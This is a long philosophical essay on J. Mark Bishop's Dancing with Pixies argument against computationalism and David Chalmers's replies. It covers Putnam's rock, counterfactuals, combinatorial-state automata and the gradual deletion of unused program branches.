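# J. Mark Bishop and David Chalmers on Counterfactuals and the Dancing with Pixies Argument

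## What does the Dancing with Pixies argument claim?

Dancing with Pixies is an argument in the philosophy of mind against the view that a machine could be conscious simply because it runs the right program. J. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, first presented it at a conference in 2000 and still defends it. In this reductio ad absurdum, Bishop supposes that a robot feels something because of its program, and tries to show that every rock and teacup would then feel the same thing. The pixies are the experiences that would then exist in all matter. The best-known critic is the philosopher David Chalmers, who replies that a rock does not run the robot's program, because the rock would not have responded correctly to other inputs.

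### Programs, traces and feelings

A phenomenal state is a felt experience, such as seeing red or being in pain. Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, distinguishes such states from sorting and identifying stimuli. A machine that reports "red" when a red card is in front of its camera has identified the color, but whether it feels anything remains an open question.

Computationalism here is the view that running the right program is enough for phenomenal states, whatever the hardware. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a computer made of toilet rolls and coloured stones. On this view, it would feel whatever an electronic computer running the same program would feel.

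Bishop uses a simple model of a computer, the finite-state automaton, to state the argument exactly. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. Bishop (2021) points out that every real computer is, strictly speaking, a finite-state automaton, because its storage is finite. An execution trace is the sequence of states that a machine passes through on one run with one series of inputs. A physical system implements an abstract machine when it really runs that machine. Philosophers disagree about what implementation requires, and most of the dispute over the pixies is about this question.

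### Putnam's rock

Bishop took the main idea from a short appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam claimed there that every ordinary open physical system (roughly, any object that outside signals can reach) implements every automaton that takes no input. In the 1960s, Putnam had done more than any other philosopher to establish the computational view of the mind. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, treat the 1988 book as a public repudiation of that view.

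Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction step by step, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 as the example. Putnam first needs the rock never to be in the same total state twice, where a total state is its physical make-up in perfect detail. He argues that this holds because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks constantly reach every such object. Chalmers does not contest this. The signals might cancel out somewhere and produce a cycle, but a proof that covered only non-repeating systems would be nearly as damaging.

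Putnam then divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals and calls the rock's total states during the first minute s1, those during the second s2, and so on up to s7. He chooses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA. He defines a physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state b as "s2 or s4 or s6", so between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through abababa. If we label a as A and b as B, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

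Putnam doesn't explicitly define implementation, but Chalmers reconstructs a definition from his discussion. A system implements an automaton without input over a period if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the formal states, such that whenever the system is in a physical state p, this causes it to pass into a physical state q, and the automaton's table leads from f(p) to f(q). The method isn't limited to the rock or the two-state automaton, since a long enough series of non-repeating states can be given any series of labels. Some readers object that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a natural physical state. Chalmers does not press this objection, because nobody has drawn an adequate objective line between natural and unnatural states.

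### One run of one program

Putnam's automata take no input, but anything with a mind takes in a great deal. When a machine takes input, its next state depends on that input as well as on its current state, so the number of sequences of states it might go through soon exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe. No simple relabelling of a rock's states captures all of these sequences. Putnam extended his argument to automata with input by claiming that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements them, such as a rock with marks that encode those inputs and outputs.

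Bishop claims only that, over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of one particular program on fixed, specified input. This is a shrewd retreat from Putnam's stronger claim, because Chalmers objected that Putnam's labelled rock reflects only a single trace of the automaton, and Bishop needs only a single trace.

Bishop adapts his worked example from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. A wheel has three positions, which are its states Q1, Q2 and Q3. It makes a third of a turn at every tick of a clock unless a brake holds it still, and a lamp lights when it reaches Q3. With the brake off, Q1 leads to Q2, Q2 to Q3 and Q3 back to Q1. With the brake on, each state leads to itself.

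If the brake can be either on or off at each tick, the wheel always has two possible next states. But if the wheel starts in Q1 and the brake will be on, on, off, off, off, the only possible sequence of states is Q1, Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1.

A second wheel has six positions and no brake, and it steps from W1 through to W6. If we label W1, W2, W3 and W6 as Q1, W4 as Q2 and W5 as Q3, the wheel matches the first wheel's trace as it turns. A rock can replace this second wheel, with six successive physical states instead of six positions.

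| Moment | Brake at the next tick | Turing's wheel | Six-position wheel | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | Q1 | W1 | s1 |
| 2 | on | Q1 | W2 | s2 |
| 3 | off | Q1 | W3 | s3 |
| 4 | off | Q2 | W4 | s4 |
| 5 | off | Q3 | W5 | s5 |
| 6 | | Q1 | W6 | s6 |

Bishop adds that the match is causal as well as sequential. Being in s1 causes the rock to enter s2, and anyone who knows the rock's present state and the labels can predict the next label. In Turing's wheel, the brake lever determines whether Q1 is followed by Q1 or Q2. In the second wheel, Q1 is also sometimes followed by Q1 and sometimes by Q2, but no part of that wheel corresponds to the lever. Whoever wrote the labels had to know the brake settings and choose the labels to fit them.

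### The reductio

In *Why Computers Can’t Feel Pain*, Bishop (2009) uses the example of Cronos, a humanoid robot at the centre of a British research project that cost about £500,000 and aimed at machine consciousness. Suppose that such a robot looks at a red square for a while and experiences red. Its input during that time is a definite series of sensor readings, which a data logger could record. Given that input, its control program goes through a single sequence of states, as Turing's wheel does, though the sequence is far longer.

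1. Over some finite period, a robot has phenomenal states purely in virtue of running its program on the input it receives. (This is computationalism, which Bishop assumes in order to refute it.)
2. With the input fixed, that run consists of one finite trace.
3. Every open physical system passes through a series of non-repeating states, and under a suitable labelling these match the robot's trace.
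4. Matching the trace is enough: whatever goes through it has the phenomenal states that the robot has.
5. Therefore every open physical system has the robot's phenomenal states.
6. That is absurd.
7. Therefore the first premise is false.

The fourth premise is the one critics contest. It does not follow from the first, because running a program may take more than going through the states of one run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for the fourth premise by elimination. He says that while the robot operates, all that happens in its hardware, considered as a computer, is a series of state transitions. The computationalist has already agreed that the material does not matter, so the transitions must produce the experience, and a rock can go through the same transitions. In a second argument for the premise, Bishop turns one robot, R1, into another, R2, by small deletions.

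The sixth premise needs much less defense. Bishop supports it by saying that panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout matter, has come to seem implausible given what scientists know about the physical world. This won't persuade a convinced panpsychist. But the conclusion in line 5 is stranger than ordinary panpsychism, and even someone who thinks that electrons have a faint inner life can reject it. The same rock can be given the labels from any program's trace, so if some programs produce experiences, the rock has all of those experiences at once, including seeing a red square, even though it has no eyes.

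The argument does not apply to some theories of consciousness. One critic worried that it proves too much, because if someone sampled the states of a human brain finely enough and labelled a rock's states to match, either the rock would be conscious or the brain would not. Bishop answers that this assumes the brain is a machine with discrete states, which is the point at issue. If experience belongs to a particular kind of physical process, or to a continuous one, copying a list of states does not copy the experience. Bishop also argues that computationalists cannot avoid the argument by appealing to randomness. Over a finite period, pseudo-random numbers can replace a random source without any detectable difference, so if a robot needed true randomness to feel, its feelings would come from the noise and not the computation.

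Bishop uses the argument alongside two others to deny that computers can replicate all human faculties. One is John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. The other is Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, a chapter on existential risk, Bishop uses these arguments to reject Stephen Hawking's fear that machines will supersede humans, but grants that limited machines, particularly autonomous weapons, may still threaten humanity.

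### Labels after the fact

In 1981, before Putnam's appendix, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote about the Chinese Room and objected that this kind of labelling works only in retrospect. Somebody has to run the program and see which states come up before they can assign the labels. Hofstadter didn't consider this a real mapping or science.

In *Dancing with Pixies*, Bishop concedes this but denies that it matters. Suppose we run the robot once in front of the red square and record its states, then run it again for the same length of time with the same input. The computationalist must say that the second run feels the same to the robot, although this time we know the trace beforehand. To make sure the input is the same, Bishop suggests disconnecting the camera and storing the pixel values for vivid red in the robot's memory, or moving the whole experiment into a simulation.

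This works well for a mechanical counter such as a car's milometer, which Bishop often uses in place of the rock, because anyone can reset the counter and write down the labels before it starts. A rock never returns to its earlier states, so on the second run its labels have to be assigned to states that nobody can describe in advance, except as "whatever state the rock is in at the fourth moment". But Hofstadter's objection is about when people learn the labels. If the rock's states match the trace, they do so whether or not anyone has worked out how, so the objection does not refute the third premise.

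### Who decides what a machine computes?

A more serious objection is that the robot really is in state Q1, while the rock is only labeled that way. Bishop answers that no system has computational states in itself. They depend on an observer who decides which physical states stand for which formal ones, whereas an object has its mass however anyone describes it.

The example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

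| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false: false | true, true: true |
| 0, 5 | 0 | false, true: false | true, false: true |
| 5, 0 | 0 | true, false: false | false, true: true |
| 5, 5 | 5 | true, true: true | false, false: false |

On the first reading the gate computes AND, since the output is true only when both inputs are. On the second it computes OR. The circuit is the same in both cases, and its physics does not favour either reading. Bishop similarly says of whole programs that a chess program could equally well control a strip of coloured lights in an art exhibition.

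The gate example shows that what a system computes depends partly on how an observer interprets it, but the argument about the rock requires more freedom of interpretation than the gate allows. Exclusive-or is true in two of the four input cases, while the gate's output differs from the rest in only one, so no assignment of true and false to the two voltages makes the gate compute exclusive-or. Bishop accepts that a system has fewer consistent readings as it grows more complex, and claims only that the observer always has some choice. Both readings of the gate also hold for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur, whereas the rock's labels cover a single run.

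### From Brussels to the journal

Peter Fletcher, a lecturer in computing and mathematics at Keele University, had already put an objection of this kind to Bishop in 1999. Chalmers raised it in the summer of 2000 in Brussels, where Bishop gave "Dancing with Pixies" as a talk. The two discussed it again in May 2001 in Durham, North Carolina, after Bishop had prepared a reply titled "Counterfactuals Can't Count". Bishop developed the Brussels talk into a chapter of *Views into the Chinese Room* (2002), a collection he edited with John Preston, and the reply into a rejoinder to Chalmers, published in *Consciousness and Cognition* in December 2002.

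## Why does Chalmers say that a rock does not run the program?

Chalmers wrote his 1996 paper against Putnam, four years before Bishop's talk in Brussels, but most of its objections also apply to Bishop's rock. Chalmers finds a fault in Putnam's construction, repairs it, and then looks for a fault in the repaired version. The repairs matter as much as the objections because they show that appealing to what a rock would have done in other circumstances is not enough to rule out minds in rocks.

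### Strong conditionals

To implement an automaton, a system must satisfy conditionals of the form "if it is in physical state p, it passes into physical state q". On the weakest reading, such a conditional holds if q happens to follow p every time p occurs during the period, or if p never occurs. Chalmers requires strong conditionals, which hold only if the system would pass into q however it came to be in p. He compares these conditionals to laws of nature. If two masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that a law of gravity.

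Putnam had already rejected a different counterfactual, that if the rock had not been in state a, it would not have passed into state b. According to the philosopher David Lewis, whether such a claim is true depends on which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought similarity was too vague to rely on. Strong conditionals don't depend on similarity, because they cover all the situations in which the system is in a, or perhaps most of them, however different they are from the actual one.

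Putnam's rock fails this test even on the transitions it actually makes, because they are not reliable. If the outside signals that Putnam relies on had been slightly different, they would have pushed the rock into a different state, perhaps one with no label. Putnam argued that a mathematically omniscient being could work out the rock's next state from its present one, but this being also knows everything that will act on the rock from outside during the next interval. Chalmers doesn't allow that extra knowledge, because he requires the present state to determine the next one by itself.

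The rock also fails on transitions that it never makes. Suppose the automaton's table includes the transitions A to B, B to A, C to D and D to E. The rock's labels cover only A and B, so nothing in the rock corresponds to C, and there is no fact about where the rock would have gone from C. Chalmers therefore amends the definition of implementation. Every formal state must have a physical state that maps onto it, and every line of the table must hold as a strong conditional, whether or not the machine uses that line on a particular run.

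Bishop's six-position wheel shows the same failure in a machine with input. If the brake had been off at the first tick, Turing's wheel would have gone from Q1 to Q2. The six-position wheel has no brake, so it would still have gone to W2, whose label is Q1. The other four ticks have the same problem.

| Tick | Brake on this run | Six-position wheel, always | Turing's wheel, had the brake been the other way |
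|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | Q1 to Q1 | Q1 to Q2 |
| 2 | on | Q1 to Q1 | Q1 to Q2 |
| 3 | off | Q1 to Q2 | Q1 to Q1 |
| 4 | off | Q2 to Q3 | Q2 to Q2 |
| 5 | off | Q3 to Q1 | Q3 to Q3 |

Changing the labels would not help. If we label W2 as Q2, the wheel gives the right result for a first tick with the brake off but the wrong result for the tick that actually occurred.

### A clock and a dial

For automata without input, both failures are easy to repair. Chalmers calls a part of a system a clock if it reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has many possible states and stays in whichever one somebody sets. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock.

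Suppose the dial is at 1 during the actual run. We label the successive clock states A, B, A, B and so on, and the clock makes these transitions reliable. The states C, D and E do not occur in this run, so we assign them to the successive clock states with the dial at 2. Under this labelling, if the system had been in C, it would have gone to D, because the clock would have moved on and the dial would have stayed at 2. We can assign any remaining formal states in the same way, using further dial settings. The last clock state needs a successor too, so the clock must never run out of new states, which Chalmers thinks is realistic enough in a continuous system. Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without input and satisfies the strong conditionals.

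Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, remarks that a wristwatch would supply both the clock and the dial. He also points out that philosophers, including Chalmers, at first expected counterfactuals alone to defeat Putnam's argument, but the clock and the dial show that they do not.

This concession is more useful to Bishop than it was to Putnam. A robot's run on fixed input is like that of an automaton without input, and a rock with a clock can reliably go through a matching series of states. Bishop cites the result and notes that it does not trouble Chalmers. Chalmers answers that automata without input are the wrong kind of thing to describe a mind. Such an automaton can only follow a fixed path that eventually ends in a cycle, or one of a few such paths, depending on where it starts.

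Chalmers argues that even if a person's life also follows only one path, as fatalists believe, that path does not fully describe the person, who would have acted differently if events had gone differently. He says that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system. In his view, cognition "requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way".

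Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed might seem to be a counterexample, since such a person has a mind but takes in nothing. Chalmers replies that the person still has the capacity for input if we count signals to the optic nerve or the visual cortex as input. If such signals arrived, the person's internal state would change in the appropriate way.

### A record of every input

For automata with input, Putnam claimed only that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements them. Even this claim doesn't follow from a system's having a clock and a dial, because the labels must now be right for every possible input, and a clock advances in the same way whatever the input.

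Chalmers again finds a repair, which is to add an input memory. A system has an input memory if every possible sequence of inputs puts it in a different state, for example because it keeps a list of them. Imagine a device that writes "on" or "off" on a strip of paper at every tick, according to the brake on Turing's wheel. We label each possible strip with the state that the wheel would be in after those inputs. A strip that reads "on, on, off, off" gets the label Q3. If the next entry is "off", the longer strip gets the label Q1, and if it is "on", the longer strip gets the label Q3, as in Turing's table. Each sequence of inputs produces a different strip, so the labels never conflict. If the device also lights a lamp whenever the wheel would, it implements Turing's wheel, although all it does inside is write a list.

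Any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton whose input-output behaviour it shares. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive. One machine might output zero whatever number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine had a list of its inputs and a dial, it would implement the second. Two people with the same behaviour would likewise implement the same automata if both carried a video camera and a dial. A theory of mind based on these automata would therefore come close to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways. Such a theory would not lead to panpsychism, since a rock does not have the right behaviour, but Chalmers wants an account on which the internal workings matter too.

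### States with parts

According to Chalmers, the problem is that each state of a finite-state automaton is a single item with no internal structure, while a brain consists of billions of parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], each of which can take a finite number of values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the input and the whole previous list, though in practice that value often depends on only a few neighbouring components.

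A physical system implements a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) if we can divide its internal state into parts, one for each component of the CSA, and map the values of those parts onto the formal values so that every transition in the rules holds as a strong conditional. Each component must have its own physical region. An ordinary finite-state automaton can compute anything a CSA can, but far fewer objects implement a CSA.

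A small invented example shows the difference. An automaton without input has two components, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, the new a is 1 if exactly one of the old a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise (an exclusive-or), and the new b is the old a.

| Old (a, b) | New (a, b) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

From (1, 0) the automaton goes to (1, 1), then (0, 1), and back to (1, 0). Turing's wheel with the brake off has the same three-step cycle, so we can label its positions to match. But no position corresponds to the automaton's fourth state, (0, 0), which must lead to itself. The wheel also has no separate parts for a and b. Under these labels, "a is 1" means that the wheel is in its first or second position, and "b is 1" means that it is in its second or third, so both describe the position of a single moving part.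 A dial could supply the missing state, but it would not give a and b separate parts.

A true implementation might be two switches in separate boxes, with wiring that resets both at every tick. If someone opened the first box when the switches were at (1, 0) and flipped its switch to 0, the wiring would then have to keep both switches at 0. Two switches have only four joint settings, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The wiring must produce the right next setting for each one, even though a run of a million steps passes through at most a million of them.

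Chalmers can also use the definition to describe the paralysed person in another way. A CSA does not need input, because its strong conditionals also cover what would happen if one internal part, such as a neuron, were in a different state.

### Too large for the universe

Chalmers then looks for a trivial way to satisfy his own definition, using a system with three components, a, b and c. Suppose each component keeps its own list of inputs, so that with input I the state [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI]. This fails for new combinations of component states, because the first component always goes from a to aI, while in the real automaton its next value usually depends on b and c too. To get every combination right, each component must record the whole previous state and the input, so [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI].

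Labels for these records never conflict, but each record is at least three times as long as the one before. After 100 steps the system has grown by a factor of 3¹⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A record that started at one millimetre would be longer than the observable universe after 63 steps. With n components the system becomes n times larger at each step, and any automaton that could plausibly underlie a mind has far more than three components. Chalmers concludes that such a system would reach the edge of the universe within a fraction of a second of a brain's life.

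These false implementations remain logically possible, which Chalmers admits is troubling. He thinks they lack the right causal structure, and suggests that the definition should perhaps require one uniform mechanism behind each formal transition, rather than an enormous list of special cases. He leaves the details as an open problem. The problem does little to help Bishop's argument, which is about ordinary rocks. It would matter to someone who believes that running the right program produces a mind as a matter of logical necessity, since that belief would have to hold even for systems that could never exist.

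The requirement of separate regions is more vulnerable. Chalmers suspects it is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory may move an item of data from place to place. Sprevak adds that different components could share one place at once, as signals of different frequencies do. He also argues that the requirement is too weak to stop Putnam. He divides a rock into adjoining regions, treats each as a Putnam rock, and counts whatever crosses the borders as signals between them. The rock then seems to implement a CSA. Sprevak says it is not hard to make these transitions support counterfactuals, but he does not show how, and this step is what makes Chalmers's own false implementation grow so fast. Sprevak's objection shows that nobody has yet defined "separate parts" well enough, but it does not show that rocks implement brains.

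Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite CSAs without input still have trivial implementations very similar to those Chalmers wanted to avoid. If that is right, the paralysed person and a robot with its input built into its program are both harder cases for Chalmers than he supposed.

### More than one program at once

Most systems, like Bishop's electronic gate, implement more than one automaton, and Chalmers accepts that an observer can choose which to describe. But whether a system satisfies a given description is objective, and only a small fraction of physical systems satisfy a complex description.

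Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, accepts this answer about rocks but shows that one machine can still implement several complex automata. He describes a gate that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. If 1 means "above 5 volts", the gate computes AND, and if 1 means "above 2.5 volts", it computes OR. Both readings support counterfactuals. An engineer could build a large machine from such gates, and if running the right program is enough for a mind, the machine might have two minds. Chalmers had already accepted that one piece of matter could have more than one mind, giving the example of a future computer running two AI programs. This consequence is strange, but it applies to specially built machines, not to ordinary objects in general.

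### From implementation to experience

The paper's argument against Putnam largely succeeds. Even if the definition of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) needs more work, a rock that happens to pass through a suitable series of states does not, in any sense that would interest an engineer, implement an automaton as complex as a brain.

Bishop, however, needs only the trace and his fourth premise, that matching the trace is enough. On Chalmers's definition, computationalism alone does not support this premise, so Chalmers can resist the reductio without proving the premise false.

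A definition of implementation cannot show that experience requires full implementation. Chalmers calls the link between computation and physical systems the easy half of the story. The harder half is to show that minds arise because of the properties that a computational description captures, which he considers plausible but not obvious. His remark about the wind-up toy and the videotape is about cognition, where it is persuasive because recognising a face or understanding a sentence is an ability, and an ability includes what someone would do in other circumstances. Pain occurs at a particular time and is not obviously an ability, so it is much less clear why a machine's pain should depend on how the machine would have responded to an input it never received.

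## Can deleting states that a machine never enters change what it experiences?

In his 2002 rejoinder, Bishop starts with a robot that fully meets Chalmers's conditions for running a conscious program. He removes, step by step, the parts of the program that the robot does not use on one run, and asks when its experience, rather than its ability, would change. The step-by-step method comes from Chalmers, who had used it to argue that a silicon machine could be conscious.

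### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same experiences. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another and connect its inputs to its outputs, whatever the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, because someone asleep does not share the experiences of an identical twin who is awake.

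Suppose that a silicon copy of Chalmers's brain had no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. If we turned the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same local job, the experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a full field of experience and nothing, and Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like that. If it faded, there would be someone partway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He reasons as well as anyone, since every chip does what its neuron did, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that the experience would not fade, though he offers this as a plausibility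 argument, not a proof.

Experience fades in ordinary life, for example when someone falls asleep. But a drowsy person also functions differently and does not believe they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Joe is strange only because his functioning stays the same while his experience fades.

### From R1 to R2

Bishop's first robot, R1, runs a program with the same fine-grained organisation as a system we know to be conscious. It looks at a red square and keeps reporting the colour. Wherever the program could branch, Bishop deletes a sequence of states that R1 does not enter on this input and replaces the branch with a fixed transition. After enough deletions, R1 becomes R2, a wind-up system that can only go through this one run.

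The procedure is easy to follow on a small machine such as Turing's wheel. If the brake stays off, the run uses only three of the six entries in the wheel's table: Q1 to Q2, Q2 to Q3, and Q3 to Q1. If an engineer deletes the entry that covers Q1 with the brake on, the wheel will leave Q1 whatever the brake does. Once the matching entries for Q2 and Q3 are also deleted, the brake lever has no effect. None of these deletions changes the run with the brake off.

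The procedure is simple only because the input is constant. If the brake were on for two ticks and then off, the wheel would sometimes go from Q1 to Q1 and sometimes from Q1 to Q2. A wheel that ignored the brake would need an extra part, such as a counter, to produce the same sequence, so the engineer would have to add machinery as well as remove it. Bishop avoids this by keeping the red square fixed in front of the robot.

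If R1 sees red and R2 feels nothing, then somewhere in the series two neighbouring robots must differ in experience. They receive the same input and go through the same states. According to Bishop, the only difference is that one has an extra sequence of states that it could have entered but did not. Code that the computer never executes would then have a direct causal influence on what the robot feels. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

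Bishop calls this a variation on fading qualia, but it relies on a different intuition. Chalmers's Joe is implausible because he is rational yet wrong about his own experience. A fading robot in Bishop's series is implausible because the fading would have to be caused by deleting states the robot never enters. Chalmers also keeps the functional organisation the same at every step, while Bishop changes it and preserves only the sequence of states the robot actually goes through.

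### The damaged frame store

Chalmers objected, in discussion with Bishop, that R1 is sensitive to its input while R2 merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a second case. R1 has a frame store, a piece of memory that holds the current camera image as numbers. Suppose the link from the camera breaks and the frame store keeps the image of a red square. R1 will then report a red square whatever is in front of it, so it is as insensitive to its surroundings as R2. But its program has not changed, and it reads the same numbers as before. Bishop concludes that its experience must also be the same, like a human hallucination of red.

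This is convincing about the damaged robot, but it doesn't help with R2, because the damaged robot still has all its branches. If other numbers got into the frame store, the robot would process them correctly, just as Chalmers's paralysed person would respond to signals in the visual cortex.

Chalmers makes this point in a short reply to Bishop on his website, where he stopped updating such replies around 2005. He thinks the counterfactual sensitivity of the cognitive processes themselves is what matters. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human, and a humanoid programmed to go through one specific series of brain states. He thinks it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the third is not. The robot with the damaged frame store is like the blind human, and R2 is like the humanoid.

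### Do the robot's beliefs survive?

Chalmers also denies that the fading qualia argument applies to Bishop's series. That argument requires the system's beliefs to stay the same while its experience fades. Chalmers says the deletions that turn R1 into a wind-up system plausibly destroy its beliefs gradually, so no robot in the series has to be both rational and badly wrong about its own experience.

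This is reasonable if beliefs are partly dispositions. R1's belief that the square is red includes a readiness to say no if someone asks whether it is green. R2 would produce the word "red" at the same moment even if someone had asked it the time. It is hard to see what beliefs R2 has at all, so it is hard to see how it could have a false one about its experience.

But the engineer can choose which branches to delete first. Mallah points out in *The partial brain thought experiment* that the engineer could spare the parts of the system that form beliefs about its own experience and remove the counterfactual sensitivity from the rest. Suppose the visual part of R1 is already a wind-up system, while the part that judges "I am seeing bright red" still works normally. If the red experience has gone, this robot is in Joe's position. If it hasn't, visual experience does not require counterfactual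 sensitivity in the visual part. Chalmers's short reply does not address this case.

Mallah adds that opponents of the original argument could copy Chalmers's reply and say that silicon chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving the person's behaviour. This criticism is weaker, because Chalmers can answer that beliefs depend on how a system functions, which the chips preserve and Bishop's deletions do not. Only someone who rejects functional accounts of both belief and experience can use the copied reply.

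Mallah, a computationalist, prefers a different reply to Bishop. Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain while feeding the remaining parts exactly the signals they would have received. Someone who had added 23 and 45 might be left with the thought "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_", and would not notice that anything was missing. Experience would disappear piece by piece without fading, and the remaining brain could be wrong about how much was left. Mallah argues that, for a computationalist, a part that only plays back a fixed sequence is no better than a missing part, so Bishop's series amounts to a brain losing more and more of its parts.

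This handles the robot with a wind-up visual part, but it gives up Chalmers's assumption that a rational system cannot be badly mistaken about its own experience, and so gives up his original argument against fading qualia. It also assumes that a part that plays back the right states contributes nothing to experience, which Bishop would deny.

A computationalist could also appeal to vagueness. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that halfway from neurons to silicon, it may be indeterminate whether someone has the original vivid experience, but definite that they have no other. The person would then have no dim experience to be wrong about, and no single replacement would definitely end their experience. A computationalist could say the same about the robots between R1 and R2, if it is vague how many branches a machine can lose and still run the program.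 They would then not have to say which deletion ends experience, but they would still have to explain why unused branches matter.

### Dispositions and the laws of experience

In his website reply, Chalmers grants that it may be hard at first to see how mere counterfactual sensitivity could affect consciousness, but says it is hard to see how any physical property could. A glass's fragility is a dispositional property, since it concerns what would happen if someone struck the glass, while its shape is a categorical property. Chalmers thinks some of the physical properties relevant to consciousness may be dispositional.

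Chalmers's answer relies on his view that the link between the physical world and experience is contingent, meaning that a brain's physical properties do not logically guarantee experience. On this view, separate laws of nature connect the two, much as the law of gravity connects mass and force. Such a law could just as well relate experience to a system's dispositions as to its current activity. Many physicalists cannot give this answer, because they hold that experience is nothing over and above the physical process and needs no extra law. The contingency allows for a law about dispositions but does not establish one. Chalmers believes in such a law because it fits our intuitive judgements about whether beings such as the blind human and the humanoid are conscious.

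Chalmers accepts that some idle parts make no difference to experience. In another thought experiment from 1995, he imagines having a spare silicon circuit in his head, with a switch that would bring it into use. He says that until someone flips the switch, the circuit plays no part in his processing, and he presumably goes on seeing red. An unused branch in R1 is equally idle during the run, but it would become active if the input changed, without anyone flipping a switch. Chalmers has to treat this difference as relevant to experience.

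The principle of organisational invariance cannot settle the matter. In 2009, Bishop summarised Chalmers as holding that, by this principle, R1 and R2 stop having the same phenomenal states as soon as they stop sharing the same fine-grained organisation. But the principle is only that systems with the same organisation have the same experience, which leaves open whether systems with different organisations can have the same experience too. In his website reply, Chalmers does not make the mistake of inferring a difference in experience from a difference in organisation. He can accept that R1 would go on seeing red after losing, say, its ability to recognise a tulip. He needs a separate claim, that a system with no counterfactual sensitivity left has no experience, and he supports it only with the comparison of the three systems.

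### What fixing the input leaves in place

Bishop says that fixing the input reduces the program's branching structure to a single sequence of states. This is true of a finite-state automaton, whose states have no parts, but not of a combinatorial-state automaton, whose components depend on one another as well as on the input.

The earlier automaton with two switches, a and b, shows that fixing a machine's input does not remove the dependencies among its internal components. The automaton has no input, yet its rules cover what would happen if someone flipped one switch by hand. Likewise, R1 with a frozen frame store has the same image at every step, but if one of its internal components had a different value, others would respond.

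To produce a wind-up system, Bishop must also remove the internal dependencies. An engineer might replace one component at a time with a device that steps through the values the component had on the recorded run. When component a has been replaced and component b has not, b still copies the previous value of a, but a no longer responds to b. Chalmers says it is not at all obvious how the gradual transition would work in a combinatorial-state automaton, but he grants that something like it is possible. He is right to grant this, since the procedure described here seems to work for any finite number of components.

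The result counts against Bishop's claim that fixing the input is enough to make R1 equivalent to an automaton that Putnam's mapping can reproduce, unless Brown is right that finite combinatorial-state automata without input also have trivial implementations. It does not show that the internal dependencies matter to experience, because Bishop can say that they too are unused on this run.

### A physical difference

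In his Tucson conference talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Chrisley (2006) defends computationalism without relying on contingent laws. He reads Bishop as arguing that if counterfactuals matter, two robots could differ in experience while differing only in non-physical ways. Chrisley replies that counterfactual properties are part of ordinary physical explanation, and that two machines that would respond differently to some input must also differ in their actual physical make-up. Deleting a transition from a robot therefore changes the robot physically.

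This answers the objection that counterfactual sensitivity is non-physical, but it does not show that the alteration affects experience, since painting the robot's case green would also alter it physically.

Bishop thinks Chrisley has a more specific difference in mind. Before a deletion, R1's computer tests a condition, such as whether a number in memory is zero, and then follows one of two branches. When Bishop replaces the branch with a fixed transition, he also removes a test that the computer performed during the run. Two neighbouring robots therefore differ in what they do, as well as in what they might have done. Bishop's 2002 description of the deletions missed this.

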